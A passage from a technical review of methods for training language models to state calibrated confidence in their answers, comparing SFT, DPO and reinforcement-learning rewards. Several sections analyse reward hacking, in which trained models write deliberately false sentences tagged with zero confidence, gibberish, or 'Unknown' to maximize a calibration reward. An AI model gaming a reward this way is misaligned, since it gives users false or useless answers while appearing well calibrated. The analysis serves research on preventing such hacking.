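The standard SFT loss ignores how far a wrong score is from the grade. Zhang and colleagues tried a regression loss that accounts for this distance, using Llama on WildHallu, and every measure got worse. The Brier score rose from 9.1% to 12.9% and the ECE-M from 15.2% to 19.8%, while the Spearman correlation fell from 51.1% to 47.1%. The researchers suggest that regression makes the model mimic absolute scores, whereas tagging requires calibrated confidence in the current sentence. This explanation is weak, because the Brier score rewards closeness to the absolute grade.

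They don't give a formula for the regression loss, and its form could matter. One common version compares the grade with the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. If a sentence is graded 5 and the model gives 10 and 0 a probability of one half each, the average is 5 and the loss is zero. Greedy decoding then writes either 10 or 0, both of which are five points off.

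### Losses that score each number

ConfTuner, from Li and colleagues, avoids this problem because its tokenized Brier score averages the squared errors of the possible scores rather than averaging the scores first. If the grade of 0.5 replaces the correctness label in the formula, the model that splits its probability between 10 and 0 has a loss of 0.25, and one that puts all its probability on 5 has a loss of zero.

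Li and colleagues train the model with only binary correctness labels, without target confidence scores. The loss is still lowest when the model states its real chance of being right, for example 67 if it answers two out of three similar questions correctly. Ordinary SFT with targets of 100 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones would instead teach the model to write 100 with probability 0.67 on these questions, so greedy decoding would produce 100 every time.

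They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and also tested them on four datasets not used in training.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before → after | Average ECE on five datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 |

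The gains were large for Llama and Ministral, but Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the dataset it was trained on. Li and colleagues describe the improvement over other methods as consistent, which is true of the averages but not of every dataset. With Qwen on StrategyQA, for example, averaging three prompted confidence values gave an ECE of 0.123, compared with 0.182 for ConfTuner.

The models trained on percentages also separated right from wrong answers better than the baselines when Li and colleagues asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. This suggests they had learned more than a habit of writing certain digits. All these tests used one confidence value per short answer. The loss would work equally well with a confidence tag after each sentence and a grade as the label, but the experiments don't show how well a model trained this way would do.

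### Targets from repeated attempts

A single right or wrong answer is a noisy indication of how likely the model was to be right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by having the model answer each question 50 times (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*).

They began with a problem in reinforcement learning. They sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers had the same concentration of high values. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model writes, so low confidence rarely gets a chance to earn its reward. They show that the push towards a confidence value i is:

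π_i × (u_i − J)

Here π_i is the probability that the model states value i, u_i is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. For example, a model might state a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.30 on questions that it gets right 30% of the time, with the negative squared error as its reward. The push towards 0.30 is 0.106 if the model states 0.30 in half of its answers, but only 0.004, about 25 times weaker, if it states 0.30 in 1% of them, even though 0.30 is exactly right.

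This matches a result from training Qwen3-8B with a calibration reward. The trained model was 39 percentage points less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The target for each answer is:

target = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × z

Here q is the share of the 50 answers that are right, and z is 1 if the answer being labelled is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 15 times out of 50, q is 0.3. A right answer to that question then gets a target of 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. The average target over all 50 answers is still 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 0.30.

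Using either half alone worked less well than combining them. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, training on correctness alone (targets of 0 and 1) gave an AUROC of 0.681 and a Brier score of 0.325. The success rate alone gave 0.733 and 0.199, and the equal mixture gave 0.797 and 0.177. The poor result for binary targets is to be expected from ordinary SFT, which trains the model only on the two ends of the scale.

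Wang and colleagues also give the confidence tokens half of the total weight in the loss, however long the reasoning is, so that the many other tokens don't outweigh the confidence score. Wrong answers contribute only to the confidence part of the loss, so the model learns to assign them low confidence without learning to generate them.

Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the training set was balanced to have the same number of examples for each target value. This gave the model a wide range of confidence values, but it also removed information about how common each value should be. The effect shows on GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems, where CalibSFT alone raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.31. The model was right about 95% of the time, so an error that large means its confidence had become far too low.

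On average over eight mathematics benchmarks, CalibSFT alone lowered the ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799. On eight benchmarks of factual questions and general reasoning, the ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. AUROC fell more on TriviaQA, from 0.758 to 0.641. Stopping after this stage would therefore improve calibration but make the confidence scores less useful for identifying false answers outside mathematics.

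Wang and colleagues also tested labels modeled on LoVeC's, in which a language model graded each mathematics answer from 0 to 10. Training on these grades gave an AUROC of 0.711 and a Brier score of 0.323, clearly worse than training on their own targets. But the grades separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.754. The result therefore shows the effect of an unreliable grader, and it doesn't extend to GPT-4o grading factual sentences with search results provided.

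Success rates are also harder to measure for long answers. A claim in one answer may be missing from the next or be worded differently there, so the developer would have to match claims across all the samples before counting them.

### LoVeC's preference pairs

DPO trains on a better and a worse version of each answer, and LoVeC makes the worse one by changing only the tags. For example, the untrained model might write that a dopamine deficiency causes Stiff Person Syndrome, and GPT-4o might grade the sentence 3.

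1. The winning version is the sentence with the tag 3.
2. The program draws a losing tag at random from the other ten scores (0, 1, 2 and 4 to 10), each with a probability of 10%. Say it draws 8.
3. The losing version is the same sentence with the tag 8.

In a longer answer, the program does this for every sentence, so all the tags in the losing version differ from the grades. The loss for a question q with winning answer y_w and losing answer y_l is:

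loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | q) / π_SFT(y_w | q)) − log(π(y_l | q) / π_SFT(y_l | q))])

Here π is the model being trained, π_SFT is a frozen copy saved after the first round of SFT, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy.

The probability of each version is the probability of the sentence times the probability of the tag. The sentence is the same in both, so its probability cancels, and the expression in square brackets becomes:

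log(π(3 | s) / π_SFT(3 | s)) − log(π(8 | s) / π_SFT(8 | s))

Only the tag probabilities after the sentence s remain. At the start, π equals π_SFT, so the expression is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the frozen copy gives the tag 3 a probability of 0.1 and the tag 8 a probability of 0.3, and training swaps these probabilities, the expression rises to 2.20 and, with β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.29.

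The two versions contain identical sentences, so the tags are the only reason to prefer one. If the sentences differed, the comparison would mix the truth of the sentences with the quality of the tags. For example, one answer might have five true sentences and poor tags, while the other has two false sentences and excellent tags. Preferring either answer would train the model towards its fault, whether poor tags or false sentences.

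The cancellation is exact only for the first sentence. The model writes the second sentence with the first tag in its context, so the sentence's probability can differ slightly after a 3 than after an 8. In practice, DPO hardly changed the prose. Llama's answers averaged 134 words both before and after training, and their average factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

DPO lowered ECE-M from SFT's 15.2% to 5.0%, and the difference is unlikely to come from greedy decoding. In the earlier example, where similar sentences get a 10 in 60% of cases and a 3 in 40%, 10 is also the preferred score in 60% of the pairs that contain both, so ideally trained DPO and SFT models would both write 10 under greedy decoding. More plausibly, SFT never learned the grades properly because most of its loss came from the prose, whereas the pairs focus nearly all of DPO's training on the tags.

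### CURE's rewritten pairs

Liu and Wang use the model's actual output, with its badly chosen confidence values, as the losing version. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, makes the winning version by using the VeriScore results to rewrite the confidence values and the reasoning behind them, but it leaves the claims unchanged. If the original model was confident of a date that the search results don't support, the new reasoning expresses doubt about the date and the new confidence value is close to 0.

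These pairs correct mistakes the model actually makes, while a random losing tag may be one it would never have written. They also teach the model to reason its way to the confidence value. Their disadvantage is that the two responses in each pair differ in more than confidence. The larger model writes the winning reasoning, so DPO may partly teach its style. The larger model also has the result of the check when it writes, so the smaller one may learn to imitate doubts for which it has no basis.

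Another reason the confidence signal is less isolated than in LoVeC is that CURE's claims come after the reasoning, so their probabilities depend on text that differs between the two versions, and they don't cancel. This may be why the stage also changed which claims the model makes, with accuracy on FactBench rising from 78.1% to 82.5%, even though the claims within each pair were the same.

### Letting the model label its own answers

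Because GPT-4o is an outside service that charges for every answer it grades, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the fact-checker. The table shows the results on WildHallu as percentages, in the order Brier score, ECE-M, Spearman correlation.

| Training | Fact-checker | Iterative tagging | Free-form tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | GPT-4o | 6.0 / 5.0 / 60.4 | 6.3 / 5.4 / 62.1 |
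| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 7.2 / 9.8 / 58.0 | 7.1 / 7.8 / 60.4 |
| SFT | GPT-4o | 9.1 / 15.2 / 51.1 | 8.9 / 15.1 / 58.8 |
| SFT | Llama-3-8B | 8.2 / 9.0 / 49.6 | 8.3 / 9.5 / 58.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the DPO results as "on-par". This is fair for the ranking of sentences, but the ECE-M nearly doubled in iterative tagging. Llama also had the same search results as GPT-4o when it graded. Comparing a sentence with a page of evidence is easier than recalling the fact, which is probably why such a small model could do it. A developer who labels this way saves the cost of GPT-4o but still has to collect the evidence.

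With SFT, Llama's labels gave better calibration than GPT-4o's but slightly worse ranking. If Llama grades more severely, its low grades could have offset the overconfidence that SFT leaves behind. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two sets of grades. Even if it is right, the two errors may not cancel on other data.

The GRPO model was also trained on grades from a frozen copy of itself, because having GPT-4o grade every new sample would have been too expensive. In iterative tagging, it was still better calibrated than the DPO model trained on GPT-4o's labels, so a weaker fact-checker did not prevent good calibration when the training rewarded the tags directly.

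## Rewards that make honest confidence pay

GRPO can reward a tag directly, so the developer needs a formula that computes the reward from the tag and the fact-checker's label. A poorly chosen formula can push every tag to an extreme. It can also lead the model to write false sentences, because a tag of 0 on an obvious falsehood is perfectly accurate.

### Proper scoring rules

Let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is f(c) if the statement is true and g(c) if it is false. For a statement that is true with probability p, the expected reward is:

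E(c, p) = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

The reward is a proper scoring rule if the honest confidence, c = p, maximizes the average reward, and strictly proper if no other confidence does.

The Brier reward is the squared error with a minus sign, so f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, the average reward is −p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest at c = p. The log reward has f(c) = log c and g(c) = log(1 − c). As c increases, its expected value changes at the rate:

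p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c) / (c(1 − c))

The denominator is always positive, so the rate is positive below p and negative above it, and this reward also peaks at p.

A linear reward subtracts the absolute difference between confidence and truth, so f(c) = −(1 − c) and g(c) = −c. The expected reward changes with c at a constant rate of 2p − 1, so it is highest at c = 1 if p is above 0.5 and at c = 0 if p is below 0.5. The table gives the expected rewards for a statement with a 70% chance of being true, using natural logarithms.

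| Stated confidence | Linear | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Graded labels reduce the problem. The linear reward then favors the median grade, while the other two favor the mean. If similar sentences get grades of 10, 9 and 2 equally often, a tag of 9 earns the highest linear reward on average, while a tag of 7 earns the highest reward under the other two.

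### LoVeC's comparison of three rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama with each kind of reward and tested it on WildHallu. The values are the Brier score, ECE-M and Spearman correlation, in that order, as percentages.

| Reward | Iterative tagging | Free-form tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 5.7 / 2.5 / 57.0 | 6.0 / 8.2 / 63.1 |
| Quadratic | 7.0 / 8.7 / 55.1 | 7.3 / 9.3 / 62.3 |
| Linear | 8.5 / 10.8 / 54.3 | 8.2 / 10.4 / 59.8 |

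The linear reward performed worst on every measure, as the theory would suggest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the log reward's lead to its being a proper scoring rule that sharply penalizes overconfident errors. The quadratic reward is also proper, so properness cannot explain why the log reward did better than it.

The log reward corrects errors near the ends of the scale much more strongly than the quadratic reward does, which may help when training on a dataset where most sentences are largely true. If a statement is 90% likely to be true and the model states 0.99, it loses an average of 0.008 under the quadratic reward and 0.144 under the log reward, compared with stating 0.90. If the statement is 60% likely to be true and the model states 0.69, the quadratic loss is the same, but the log loss is only 0.018. Any benefit would come from how training proceeds, since the theory of scoring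 rules gives no general reason to prefer one proper reward over another.

The evidence for the ranking is also limited. The gap in ECE-M is large in iterative tagging but only 1.1 points in free-form tagging. Zhang and colleagues report one result per reward, with no measure of how much results vary across training runs.

### How a proper reward can favor falsehood

A proper reward makes the honest tag the best one for a given sentence, but in free-form tagging the model also chooses the sentence. Under the Brier reward, an honest tag receives −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the sentence is true. This is 0 for both a certain truth tagged 10 and a certain falsehood tagged 0, but −0.21 for a guess with a 70% chance of being true. A model trained only on this reward would therefore get a higher reward by writing that Paris is the capital of Spain, tagged 0, than by guessing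 an obscure person's birthplace and tagging the guess 7.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it doesn't require outright refusal to answer. A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly could give its best answer one time in ten, write gibberish otherwise and always state a confidence of 0.07. It would then be right 7% of the time and perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier reward would rise from −0.21 to −0.065.

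They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability.** The reward for a right answer rises with confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
- **Proper scoring.** For every p, the expected reward is highest at c = p and nowhere else.
- **Best effort.** The expected reward for honest confidence, E(p, p), rises with p.

Each condition has a weak version that permits ties. Tan and colleagues also prove that proper scoring implies interpretability, so a developer only has to check the other two conditions.

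Their main theorem turns the conditions into a short test. A reward with smooth f and g passes the weak version on the whole scale exactly when:

1. f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c, where the prime denotes the rate of change. Call this common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

If h(c) is always negative, the reward also passes the strict version. The equality in the test comes from requiring the expected reward to have zero slope at c = p. When the equality holds, the slope at any other c is (c − p) × h(c), so a negative h makes the expected reward rise until c reaches p and fall after that.

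Best effort requires that the honest reward never fall as p rises. Its slope is f(p) − g(p), which is smallest at the lowest confidence because f rises and g falls. It is therefore enough to check that a true statement with the lowest tag earns at least as much as a false one with the same tag. The plain log and Brier rewards fail this check, because at tag 0 a true statement gets the worst possible reward and a false one gets the best.

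A bonus for correctness solves this problem only if it is large enough. The table shows the average score for honest confidence under some of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested. An answer that is certain to be false, given with zero confidence, scores 0 in every row, so a negative value means that the false answer scores higher than honest confidence.

| Reward | If right, f(c) | If wrong, g(c) | Honest, p = 0.3 | Honest, p = 0.7 | Non-hackable? |
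|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Weakly |
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.21 | −0.21 | No |
| Log | log c | log(1 − c) | −0.61 | −0.61 | No |
| Bonus + log | 1 + log c | log(1 − c) | −0.31 | 0.09 | No |
| Bonus + double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −0.12 | 0.28 | No |
| Bonus + Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.09 | 0.49 | Strictly |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + log(1 − c) | 0.05 | 0.34 | Strictly |

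If the reward is a correctness bonus plus a doubled Brier penalty, an answer that is sure to be false, given with zero confidence, has a higher expected reward than any honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. With a log penalty instead, that threshold rises to about 65%.

### Accuracy after training on hackable rewards

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA, whose questions come with source texts. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two of the sources at random, which left some questions without the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

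| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA: easy / medium / hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Log | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bonus + log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Bonus + double Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Bonus + Brier | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
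| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 / 40.0 / 19.2 | 64.4 |

Without a bonus, the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Some models trained on hackable rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which counts as a wrong answer with perfect calibration.

On the modified HotpotQA, the insufficient bonuses reduced accuracy most on hard questions. With double Brier, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than it did when rewarded for correctness only. This matches the theory's prediction, since honest guesses on hard questions are the least likely to reach the break-even point.

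On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero, even though a model that knew its chances on each problem would still have attempted those above the break-even point. One explanation is that the model could not tell which problems it would solve. Its best estimate for every problem would then be its average accuracy, and the model trained only for correctness was right on just 39% to 53% of problems, depending on the difficulty level. On the original HotpotQA, where training only for correctness gave 66% accuracy, even the log reward with a bonus did little harm.

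Non-hackable rewards mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, as Tan and colleagues conclude. The hybrid is a clear exception on DeepMath, where its accuracy on easy problems was 33%, compared with 53% for correctness-only training. Its accuracy was also lower at the other two difficulty levels.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that better answers get a higher expected reward but not how much higher. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward with correctness only, 0.03 with the bonus and Brier, and 0.016 with the hybrid. Under the last two, a model that starts with poor answers to hard problems gets little extra reward for improving them. This is a plausible cause of the drop, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

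The hybrid reward has the advantage of penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence. For a statement with a 70% chance of being true, stating 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.13 compared with stating 0.7, and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. The Brier reward falls by 0.04 for either error. Tan and colleagues built two further families of non-hackable rewards that penalize either overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily. The trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the direction their rewards favored. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which they attribute to frequent formatting errors.

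### RLCR and the price of a wrong answer

RLCR, the system that states its confidence after the answer, uses the bonus with the Brier reward. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = z − (z − c)²

This gives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², with derivatives f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c. Dividing f′(c) by c − 1 and g′(c) by c gives −2 in both cases, so h is negative throughout. At c = 0, both f and g are 0, so the reward passes the remaining test with no margin. Any heavier weight on the squared error would make it hackable, which is why double Brier fails.

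Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR and, according to Tan and colleagues, proved that it creates both incentives when the correctness bonus is fixed. The newer theorem also covers bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. Under RLCR, an answer with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of p² if the model states its confidence honestly. That average is 0 for an answer sure to be wrong, 0.49 for one with a 70% chance of being correct and 1 for one sure to be correct.

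No fixed bonus can prevent hacking of the log reward if the confidence c can get arbitrarily close to 0, because log c then falls without limit. Tan and colleagues avoided hacking by multiplying the log term by about 0.19 and keeping the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1. Accuracy then stayed at the same level as with a correctness-only reward on all four datasets.

Another route to non-hackable rewards starts with quiz scoring. Kalai and colleagues' scheme, as described by Tan and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under the earlier formula for deciding which claims to show, the threshold is then exactly t, so a model gains from answering when its confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

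A single threshold teaches the model only whether to answer. To reward a numerical confidence, one can let the model answer at every threshold below its stated c, and add up the points with a weight w(t) for each threshold:

f(c) = ∫ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt, both from 0 to c

Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable reward has this form, apart from constants that give right answers at least as much as wrong ones. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives RLCR's reward, and w(t) = 1 gives the hybrid. RLCR's reward therefore puts more weight on users who accept risky answers, while the hybrid weights all thresholds equally. For a wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence, RLCR deducts 0.90 and the hybrid deducts 2.05. A developer who knows roughly how cautious the users are could choose w(t) to match.

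The theorem has limits for long answers because it assumes one answer per question and a label of right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit for future work. A model free to choose its topic would also earn the highest reward under all these schemes by writing a paragraph of obvious truths, each tagged 10, so the developer still needs a separate reward for useful detail.

### RL-ARC: confidence in the reasoning

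Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add a second stated value to RLCR. The model gives its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as its confidence in the answer, c. The reward is RLCR's, minus one of two penalties:

right answer: a × (c − r)²

wrong answer: b × r²

The constants a and b set the strength of the penalties. No one checks the reasoning during training, so only the correctness of the answer shapes r. The table lists accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order, for two models trained on BigMath. "Other" averages six sets of factual questions and general reasoning tasks.

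| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, math | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen3-8B, math | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% / 0.40 / 0.45 | 47.6% / 0.50 / 0.50 | 66.6% / 0.32 / 0.66 | 47.2% / 0.48 / 0.55 |
| RLCR | 54.8% / 0.22 / 0.58 | 46.0% / 0.20 / 0.54 | 66.0% / 0.16 / 0.76 | 51.0% / 0.22 / 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% / 0.18 / 0.60 | 47.3% / 0.16 / 0.54 | 66.1% / 0.15 / 0.83 | 51.6% / 0.17 / 0.69 |

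RLCR lowered mathematics accuracy by about two points with Qwen2.5-7B, and by seven points with a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (52.1% against 59.5%). So a reward can be non-hackable and still slow the learning of right answers. RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen and more than half for Llama.

On the other tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC stayed at 0.54 with both methods, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Most of the improvement in its ECE there must therefore come from lower confidence overall.

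The RL-ARC reward is also not proper for the answer confidence. Setting the slopes of the expected reward in c and r to zero gives:

c = p − p × a × (c − r)

When both penalties are active and there is some chance of error, the best r is below c, so the best c is below p. For example, if a and b are both 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.58. Lowering confidence this way can improve the ECE of an overconfident model, but it would worsen the ECE of one that was already calibrated.

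With only one of the penalties, the best answer confidence c is again p. In Lee and Lee's ablation on the other tasks, the penalty for wrong answers alone reduced the ECE from 0.20 to 0.15. That penalty alone doesn't change the best c, so the gain must come from how training proceeds. Perhaps learning to lower r also makes the model lower c.

### What LoVeC's code rewards

Rewarding Doubt, an earlier system for short answers, trains confidence with a log reward that clips values near 0 and 1, as Tan and colleagues describe it. After training on 174,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 85.9% and an ECE of 2.2% there, according to Zhang and colleagues. They use a similar reward for LoVeC, and their published code computes it for each sentence in four steps:

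1. Divide the tag and the grade by ten to get c and y, and clip c to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. The loss is L = −[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)].
2. Compute 10 × (1 − L / 6.91). The constant is half the largest possible loss, so the result runs from −10 to 10.
3. Raise the size of the result to the power 1.5 and keep its sign. This stretches the range to about ±31.6.
4. Add 0.15 times the grade, a bonus of up to 1.5.

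A missing or invalid tag gets −30. Zhang and colleagues don't list the resulting rewards, but they are easy to compute for sentences that are entirely true (grade 10) or entirely false (grade 0):

| Tag | True sentence | False sentence | Average if 70% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30.1 | 31.6 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| 7 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| 9 | 32.4 | 17.2 | 27.8 |
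| 10 | 33.1 | −31.6 | 13.7 |

A claim with a 70% chance of being true gets the highest average reward when it has the honest tag of 7, as intended. But that reward is 28.6, while a claim that is certainly false gets 31.6 when tagged 0. An honestly tagged claim needs about a 95% chance of being true to get a higher average reward than the false one. The reward for a whole answer is the average over its sentences, so adding one certainly false claim to four 70% claims raises the answer's average reward from 28.6 to 29.2.

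Sentences of mixed quality also receive low rewards. A sentence with a grade of 7 earns only 28.6 even if the model predicts the grade exactly, because the log loss is above zero for any grade between the two ends of the scale. Under the quadratic reward, an exactly predicted 7 would earn as much as an exactly predicted 10, leaving aside the bonus.

A smaller side effect of the power of 1.5 is that it makes the reward slightly improper. For tags from 1 to 9, each additional unit of loss lowers the reward by less as the loss grows, so large errors are penalized too lightly. On a continuous scale, the best confidence would be about 0.716 for a 70% claim and about 0.918 for a 90% claim. On the eleven-point scale, the best tag usually stays the same. For instance, the probability at which a tag of 8 becomes better than a tag of 7 falls only from 0.752 to 0.735.

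The log reward also penalizes a false sentence tagged 10 so heavily that a 10 has a higher expected reward than a 9 only if the sentence is at least 98.5% likely to be true. A sentence that is 96% likely to be true should therefore get a 9, even though 96% rounds to 10.

### Why LoVeC's factuality did not fall

By these figures, LoVeC's reward is clearly hackable, but Zhang and colleagues found no drop in factuality after GRPO training. Several features of the training may have prevented a drop, though no experiment separates their effects.

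The original model rarely writes deliberate nonsense, so GRPO's penalty for moving away from that model discourages such text. Training also lasted only one epoch, or 5,667 steps, after the initial fine-tuning. During that time the mean reward rose from 13.9 to 29.8 while ECE-M fell from 15.2% to 2.5%, so most of the available reward came from better tags. The reward was still rising when training ended, up from 28.1 at step 4,500, so a longer run might behave differently.

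The task itself may matter as much. Tan and colleagues' questions each have a fixed answer, so on a hard question a model can be sure only of a wrong answer. A paragraph about a person or company leaves room for safe, true statements, which earn 33.1 thanks to the small bonus, more than a statement sure to be false. GRPO also can't reward such a statement until the model writes one. A model can easily happen to answer "Unknown" in a quiz, but it is unlikely to write a plainly false sentence tagged 0 in an encyclopedic paragraph.

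This luck may not hold for a developer who trains for longer or weakens the penalty. LoVeC's reward would need a correctness bonus of about 63, instead of 1.5, to meet the theorem's condition at the lowest tag. Treating the lowest and highest tags as 0.05 and 0.95 would reduce the required bonus to about 18. RLCR's formula meets the condition with a bonus no larger than the greatest possible squared error, but it corrects less strongly than the log reward near the ends of the scale. Applying the calibration reward only to the tag's tokens would remove the direct incentive to change the sentence.

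## Which tokens the reward should reach

GRPO compares the reward r of each sampled output with the rewards of its group and converts it into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In standard GRPO, every token of an output has the same advantage, whether it belongs to a fact or to a confidence tag, so training makes all of them more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

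Suppose the model samples two answers about a composer. Answer A contains only true sentences, each tagged 2, and answer B contains only false ones, each tagged 1. Under the Brier reward, A gets −0.64 and B gets −0.01. With RLCR's correctness bonus, A gets 0.36 and B still gets −0.01.

| | Answer A (true, tagged 2) | Answer B (false, tagged 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Desired change for the sentences | More likely | Less likely |
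| Desired change for the tags | Less likely | More likely |
| Advantage of every token, Brier reward | −1 | +1 |
| Advantage of every token, bonus + Brier | +1 | −1 |

Neither reward produces all four desired changes. The Brier reward makes B's false sentences more likely, while the version with the bonus makes A's bad tags more likely.

The harm to the tags is mostly noise. Similar true sentences tagged 8 or 9 in other samples get higher rewards than those tagged 2, so the tags still improve on average, but learning takes more samples. The effect on the sentences may not average out, because a calibration reward without a large enough bonus can favor statements the model is sure are false over honest guesses.

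### One reward for the whole output

LoVeC averages its reward over the sentences of an output and applies the resulting advantage to every token. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength because they treat a sentence and its tag as one action, so the model can also revise the sentence to improve calibration, for example by leaving out a date whose accuracy it cannot judge.

The average also hides individual mistakes. Take an answer with five true sentences and one false one, all tagged 9. LoVeC's reward code gives each true sentence 32.4 and the false one 17.2, for an average of 29.9. If the other samples average 28, training makes all six tags more likely, including the 9 on the false sentence.

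### CoCA: separate advantages for confidence and answer

CoCA, which states its confidence before the answer, computes two rewards per sample. For a group of G samples, with z_i = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they are:

success rate: p̂ = (1/G) × Σ z_i

answer reward: z_i

confidence reward: −(c_i − p̂)²

Training converts each reward into an advantage within the group. The answer advantage applies only to the answer tokens, and the confidence advantage only to the confidence tokens. Because the success rate comes from the current samples, the target follows the model's changing ability without relabeling.

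Suppose 5 of 8 samples are correct, so the target is 0.625:

| Sample | Answer | Stated confidence | Confidence reward | Confidence advantage | Answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.9 | −0.076 | −0.43 | +0.77 |
| 2 | Right | 0.6 | −0.001 | +1.08 | +0.77 |
| 3 | Right | 0.8 | −0.031 | +0.48 | +0.77 |
| 4 | Right | 1.0 | −0.141 | −1.74 | +0.77 |
| 5 | Right | 0.7 | −0.006 | +0.98 | +0.77 |
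| 6 | Wrong | 0.9 | −0.076 | −0.43 | −1.29 |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.6 | −0.001 | +1.08 | −1.29 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.3 | −0.106 | −1.03 | −1.29 |

In sample 4, training makes the right answer more likely and the confidence of 1.0 less likely, which a single advantage could not do. Samples 2 and 7 have the same confidence advantage although only one of them is right, which makes sense because the model states its confidence before it has an answer. If all eight answers were right, the answer advantages would be zero, but training would still push the confidence towards 1.

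With only eight samples, the target is noisy. If the real success rate is 0.6, the observed one has a standard deviation of 0.17. The expected squared error is still lowest when the stated confidence equals the real rate.

Li and colleagues found that the method also works well outside the domain it was trained on. They trained Llama-3-8B on mathematics alone, which lowered its ECE on mathematics from 0.63 to 0.07 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.15 and AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

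To test the separation itself, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with both rewards applied to the whole response, and compared it with the segmented version:

| Reward | Measure | Math | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented | Accuracy | 49.9% | 77.5% | 29.0% |
| | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| | ECE | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
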